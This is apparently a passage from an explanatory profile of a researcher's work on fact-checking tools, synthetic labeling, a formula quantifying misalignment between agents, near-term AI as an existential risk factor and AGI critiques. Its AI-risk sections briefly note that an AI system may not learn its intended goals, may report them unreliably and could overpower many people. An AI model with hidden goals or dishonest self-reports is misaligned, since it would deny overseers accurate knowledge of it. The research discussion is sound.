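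1. **Selection.** A model called Sentence-T5 turns every tweet and claim into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The system keeps the 25 claims nearest to each tweet.
2. **Re-ranking.** GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, estimates how probable the tweet t would be if it followed each claim c, written p(t | c). The claim that makes the tweet most probable comes first.

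The first stage makes the second practical, because running GPT-Neo on every possible pair would take far longer. They trained GPT-Neo to increase log p(t | c) − log p(t), which measures how much more probable the tweet becomes when the model is given the claim. This can work without examples of wrong matches, although they found that adding some helped.

The competition scored each tweet 1 if the correct claim ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, with 0 for any lower rank. The lab won with an average score of 0.956, ahead of the runner-up's 0.922, and ranked the correct claim first for 94% of tweets.

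Most of the improvement came from re-ranking. On the previous year's test, Sentence-T5 alone scored 0.862 and the full system 0.960. An existing method of training with wrong matches reached 0.952, so the new objective added only 0.008. The competition was also easier than real use, where many posts match no existing fact-check and the system would have to detect those cases.

### SynDy: training data from language models

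Claim matching requires training examples, which are scarce for the communities the lab hoped to help. In 2017, anti-vaccine misinformation aimed at Somali Americans in Minneapolis contributed to a measles outbreak. Mainstream fact-checkers often miss such campaigns, and community groups rarely have the money to label thousands of posts.

*SynDy* (Shliselberg, Hale and colleagues, 2024) used a large language model to do the labeling. Given a topic, GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests search terms, which the program uses to collect Reddit posts. The model then labels each post with its claim and topic, and generates other claims that the post's claim supports or undermines. A separate step groups differently worded labels that mean the same thing. Developers can use the results to train smaller, cheaper models.

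The researchers tested the labels on existing data sets. The first three rows below use average precision, which is higher when correct matches appear near the top of the list. The last row uses F1 averaged over the two relationships.

| Task and data set | No task training | Human labels | SynDy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim matching (CheckThat!) | 0.824 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Topic grouping (CardiffNLP) | 0.660 | 0.753 | 0.702 |
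| Topic grouping (Perspectrum) | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Support or undermine (Perspectrum) | not available | 0.907 | 0.863 |

SynDy's labels were as good as human ones for claim matching, and models trained on them beat the untrained model wherever the researchers compared the two. But the tests used established benchmarks rather than the neglected topics that motivated the project. Shliselberg and colleagues also left cross-language work to later research, although much of the misinformation they had in mind is not in English.

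Scott Hale, of Meedan and the University of Oxford, connected this research to people who could use it. Meedan is a nonprofit that builds fact-checking software, including tiplines where people send suspicious messages and receive fact-checks through apps such as WhatsApp. In 2024 the team was adding SynDy to these tiplines, which served more than 230,000 users a year. It also planned to include SynDy in Co-Insights, a Meedan-led project with Asian American and Pacific Islander organizations.

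### Collaborators and funding

Hale was also a co-investigator on BRIMI and co-wrote both curriculum papers. Murai, who was joint senior author of those papers with Dori-Hacohen, was at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in Brazil in 2021 and later moved to Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Aidan Kierans and Avijit Ghosh worked with Dori-Hacohen on measuring misalignment. RIET Lab congratulated Ghosh on an op-ed about AI ethics in *Dainik Bhaskar*, a Hindi newspaper, but its news page does not state his position or mention Kierans.

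Dori-Hacohen reports having been principal or co-principal investigator on $7.5 million of NSF funding in her UConn profile, and on $7.7 million in her profile on Qwoted, a service for journalists looking for experts. Neither profile lists the awards. AuCoDe's two grants and BRIMI (IIS-2147305) total between $1.4 million and $1.6 million. Much of the rest probably came from NSF's Convergence Accelerator, which supported Co-Insights and an earlier Meedan-led project, FACT-CHAMP. The lab's fact-checking papers acknowledge an Accelerator contract (49100421C0035) but don't give its value. Several universities took part in Co-Insights, so her total probably includes a good deal of money that went to other institutions.

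She also advocates publicly for disabled and neurodivergent researchers. Diversability, a disability organization, named her to its 2023 D-30 Disability Impact List. At the time, she described herself as one of very few disabled principal investigators in academia.

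## How she came to work on AI risk

Dori-Hacohen does not appear to have published an account of why she took up AI risk, but she was working on it by February 2022. At the end of that month, six months after she joined UConn, she had two co-authored talks at SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. In one, she and two colleagues applied her measure of contention to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the other, *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor*, she and Benjamin Bucknall argued that AI could add to existential risk without reaching AGI.

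The project with Bucknall may be the older of the two. Several web references in the paper have an access date of August 26, 2021, in the month Dori-Hacohen started at UConn, although Bucknall could have looked them up before meeting her. Bucknall worked on the project as a research intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and the organization AI Safety Support put the two researchers in touch.

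### The SafeAI talk

The slides for the alignment talk, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), begin with a request for help with a response to NSF. The agency was collecting ideas for its 2023 Convergence Accelerator, and the deadline was that same day, February 28. The researchers were coordinating a response that proposed AI safety as a theme, and they told the audience it could lead to more than $9 million in funding. In their finished paper, they instead credit the NSF and Amazon grant behind BRIMI, so money for research on medical bias also supported Dori-Hacohen's work on alignment.

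The questions behind the talk, listed on a backup slide, come from a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. They pointed out that alignment with humanity is difficult to define because humanity has many members with different interests, and asked where to draw the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned". Contention offered a way to approach both problems because it depends on the population and is a score instead of a yes-or-no label.

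The main example was a Russian disinformation bot on social media. The bot does what its operators want but works against its readers, so calling it simply "aligned" or "misaligned" accounts for only one of these groups. The researchers also asked whether the distinction between misinformation and disinformation has a counterpart in alignment, but left the question open.

### From contention to misalignment

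In the model, people become agents, which can be humans or AI systems. Topics become "problem areas", such as grocery shopping, and stances become goals. Misalignment is the chance that two randomly chosen agents have conflicting goals in a problem area.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which each agent has at most one goal and all the goals rule one another out:

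P(misaligned | A, p) = Σ 2·|Aᵢ|·|Aⱼ| / (|A|·(|A| − 1))

Here A is the set of agents, p is the problem area, and Aᵢ and Aⱼ are groups of agents with different goals. The sum works as it does for contention, but the denominator differs slightly because the two agents must be distinct.

Suppose 60 people want accurate news about an election and 40 bots are trying to mislead them. Misalignment is 2 × 60 × 40 / (100 × 99), or 0.485. The contention formula, which allows the same agent to be drawn twice, gives 0.48 before normalization. Among the bots alone, misalignment is 0 because they all have the same goal.

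Kierans and colleagues state that with k goals the score is always below (k − 1)/k, which is one half for two goals. This isn't quite right for small groups. Two agents with opposing goals score 1, and the maximum approaches one half only as the population grows.

The full model allows for partial conflict and differences in how much agents care. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c between 0 and 1, and each agent gives the problem area a weight w between 0 and 1. A pair of agents contributes c·√(w₁·w₂), so a conflict counts for less if either agent is nearly indifferent. The model averages these contributions over all pairs, then averages the results across problem areas.

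### Simulations and case studies

The researchers ran five sets of simulations. When they gave agents one of several opposing goals at random, misalignment settled at a stable value as the population grew, regardless of the number of problem areas. Adding goals increased misalignment, which approached 0.75 with four. Misalignment was highest when agents were evenly divided and fell as one goal became dominant. Giving a group's goal less weight also reduced it. When conflict varied between problem areas, misalignment depended only on the average level of conflict.

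All of these results follow from the formula. The simulations show how the measure behaves, but they can't show whether it matches real-world conflicts.

The first case study involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system, whose objective is to maximize the value of each order. For groceries, their goals mostly agree, and misalignment is 0.09. For household items, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and misalignment rises to 0.42. The table shows how the household figure arises.

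| Pair | Conflict | Combined weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.42 |

More than half of the total comes from the customer and the recommender. The retailer also partly conflicts with its own software, because customers return purchases they regret. The average for the two problem areas is 0.26. The researchers chose the weights and conflict values themselves, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

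In the other case study, a driverless car meets an unexpected pedestrian. The study uses eight problem areas, including collisions, red lights and speed. The car's weights come from the penalties in a driving simulator. The car and the pedestrian have the same goal in every area, which means no conflict under the model's rules, but the researchers assumed that the two might still disagree about how to avoid an accident.

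This case also shows that averaging can hide a serious conflict among minor ones. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians and complete conflict, the published weights give a misalignment of about 0.35 for hitting a pedestrian, but averaging in the seven less important areas reduces the overall score to about 0.11.

Another limitation, more important for AI risk, is that the model counts every agent equally and doesn't account for power, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge. If 999 people agree and one AI system opposes them, misalignment is only 0.002, even if that system could overpower everyone else. The measure is much better suited to large groups of comparable agents than to the single powerful system that many alignment researchers worry about.

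An AI system's goals are also hard to determine. Dori-Hacohen could calculate contention from votes and opinion polls, but an AI system may not have learned the goal its developers intended, and its answers about its goals may be unreliable. Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn what agents' goals are.

An early version of the work, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, won the AI Risk Analysis Award at the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, according to UConn School of Computing's *Kierans, Hazan, Dori-Hacohen paper Receives Award* (2023). In that version's abstract, the researchers left "more thorough verification" for later. Kierans and colleagues published the full paper in AAAI's alignment track in April 2025.

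The lead author, Aidan Kierans, is Dori-Hacohen's PhD student and has been more open about motives. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, Kierans wrote that AI poses "unacceptable existential and catastrophic risks" (Future of Life Institute's *Aidan Kierans*). Dori-Hacohen's own reasons may differ. Kierans also founded Beneficial and Ethical AI at UConn (BEACON), a student group that offered fellowships in AI safety and policy. In The Daily Campus' *Artificial Intelligence poses novel social threats, researchers prepare for the worst* (2024), Kierans named misinformation as the most likely harm from AI.

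### Current AI as a risk factor

When Dori-Hacohen and Bucknall began working together, most discussion of existential risk from AI was about systems at least as capable as people. Researchers who studied present harms, such as surveillance, rarely discussed extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried to connect the two fields in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). The paper came out a few months before ChatGPT, and many of its examples involve recommender systems, facial recognition and cyberattacks.

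They took the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition also covers conditions that leave people less able to respond to a catastrophe. The catastrophe could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dictatorship. The standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival by itself but could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop more dangerous ones.

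One of their paths to catastrophe involves power relations. If the United States and China each fear falling behind in AI, they may begin to treat it as an arms race. That would make international cooperation harder, and AI tools for cyberattacks would add to the tension. If the rivalry became military, a nuclear first strike would be more likely, and a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, widespread famine and possibly extinction.

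Another path involves information and is closer to Dori-Hacohen's earlier research. Social media companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer, so their recommender systems promote posts that hold attention, often by making people angry. Users become more polarized and spread more misinformation, and disinformation campaigns exploit the divisions. In a pandemic, misinformed people may refuse vaccines, and a divided legislature may fail to act. A disease that a better-informed society could have contained might then do far more harm.

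Neither path requires AGI, or even an AI system with its own goals. This part of the argument is convincing, because people and governments do the damage and AI only has to influence what they believe or fear.

Some of the individual steps have better evidence than others. For several steps on the information path, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite AuCoDe's 2021 position paper, which did not measure any of these effects. A later event supports their expectation that people would use AI-generated media to deceive the public. In January 2024, according to The Daily Campus, voters in New Hampshire received calls with an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice. But one incident is little evidence of how often such deception changes votes, and even less of whether it would weaken a society's response to a catastrophe.

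The biggest gap is that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not estimate how likely any path is. Differences in the likelihood of each step compound along a path. If each of a path's four steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 6%, but if each has a 10% chance, it is one in 10,000. The paper's diagram would look the same in both cases because it only shows how the steps connect.

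Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen used the diagram to make a rough comparison, suggesting that rivalry between states deserved particular attention because it affected five of their six sources of risk, while AI's effect on relations between states and citizens contributed only to the risk of lasting repression. They cautioned that such comparisons were "speculative at best". They said little about AI's benefits, so their analysis cannot settle whether AI increases existential risk overall.

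They pointed out that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would be extremely valuable. That is a reason to take unlikely paths seriously, but it applies to every path, so it does not help in choosing between them. Almost any serious social problem could count as a risk factor under such a broad definition. They called the paper a first step and suggested that others try to add numbers.

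### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Fortune (2023), the letter also called on governments to set up AI regulators, make companies liable for harm and develop ways to label AI-generated content. It cited 12 pieces of research to support its warning, including Dori-Hacohen's paper with Bucknall.

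Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that she agreed with some points in the letter but objected to the way it cited her work, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story, which doesn't identify those points. Reuters' corrected version, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, omits her partial agreement. The correction notice only concerns Musk's funding of the institute, so there is no sign that she changed her mind.

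She objected mainly to the letter tying the danger to very capable AI. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She added that some non-existential risks are important but do not get the same "Hollywood-level attention".

She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was about to start charging researchers for data, which she said had already affected her lab's work. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk had not helped draft the letter.

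Tegmark replied to the complaint about citations by saying that citing someone implied only that they endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter. But the sentence, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, says that research has shown the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had deliberately written about AI that did not need such intelligence to pose risks. Dori-Hacohen's objection was fair, because the citation obscured the paper's main point. Still, the paper does warn that an arms race could lead to unsafe AGI, and Tegmark could have answered that if weaker systems are dangerous, more capable ones probably are too.

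She is a signatory of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, so the dispute over the pause letter did not mean that she rejected concern about extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the statement was published on May 30, 2023, two months after the letter, though the list of signatories does not show when she signed. The statement does not mention AGI or human-level intelligence, so it is consistent with her objection to the letter. Her Qwoted profile mentions the letter's citation of her work alongside her awards.

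### Against AGI as a goal

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had also criticized the pause letter, which cited her research. In 2025 she and Dori-Hacohen co-wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) with 14 others. It was a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Dori-Hacohen was the last author and one of five corresponding authors, but the paper does not attribute specific arguments to her.

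The group first complains that people use "AGI" as if they agreed on what it meant. Two researchers could both be working toward AGI and want very different things. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to news reports the group cites, OpenAI and Microsoft had also privately agreed to define it as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

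The group connects several other problems to this vagueness. Claims about AGI are hard to test because almost any result can count as progress toward an undefined goal. Definitions of intelligence involve judgments about which abilities matter, even when researchers present them as purely technical. Money and prestige encourage people to chase high benchmark scores that may not reflect how useful a system is, and developers who promise a "general" system can put off deciding what it is for. Because computing power is expensive, large companies have a strong influence over the field's goals, while many communities and academic disciplines have little say.

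Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them.

A serious objection is that researchers could fix the definition of AGI instead of giving it up as a goal. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed defining levels of AGI, much like the standard levels for driverless cars. Clear levels could make progress measurable and help governments prepare for systems with broad abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but reply that people often favor AGI because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They also think the term attracts so much hype that careful definitions would not control how others use it.

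The point about hype is plausible, but the group does not measure how much talk of AGI worsens problems that it says already existed. If the field needs a single overarching goal, the group proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is open to the same criticism as AGI, because people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. The group answers that established methods can check whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods work best for a particular product and group of users, so they support specific goals better than a new overarching one.
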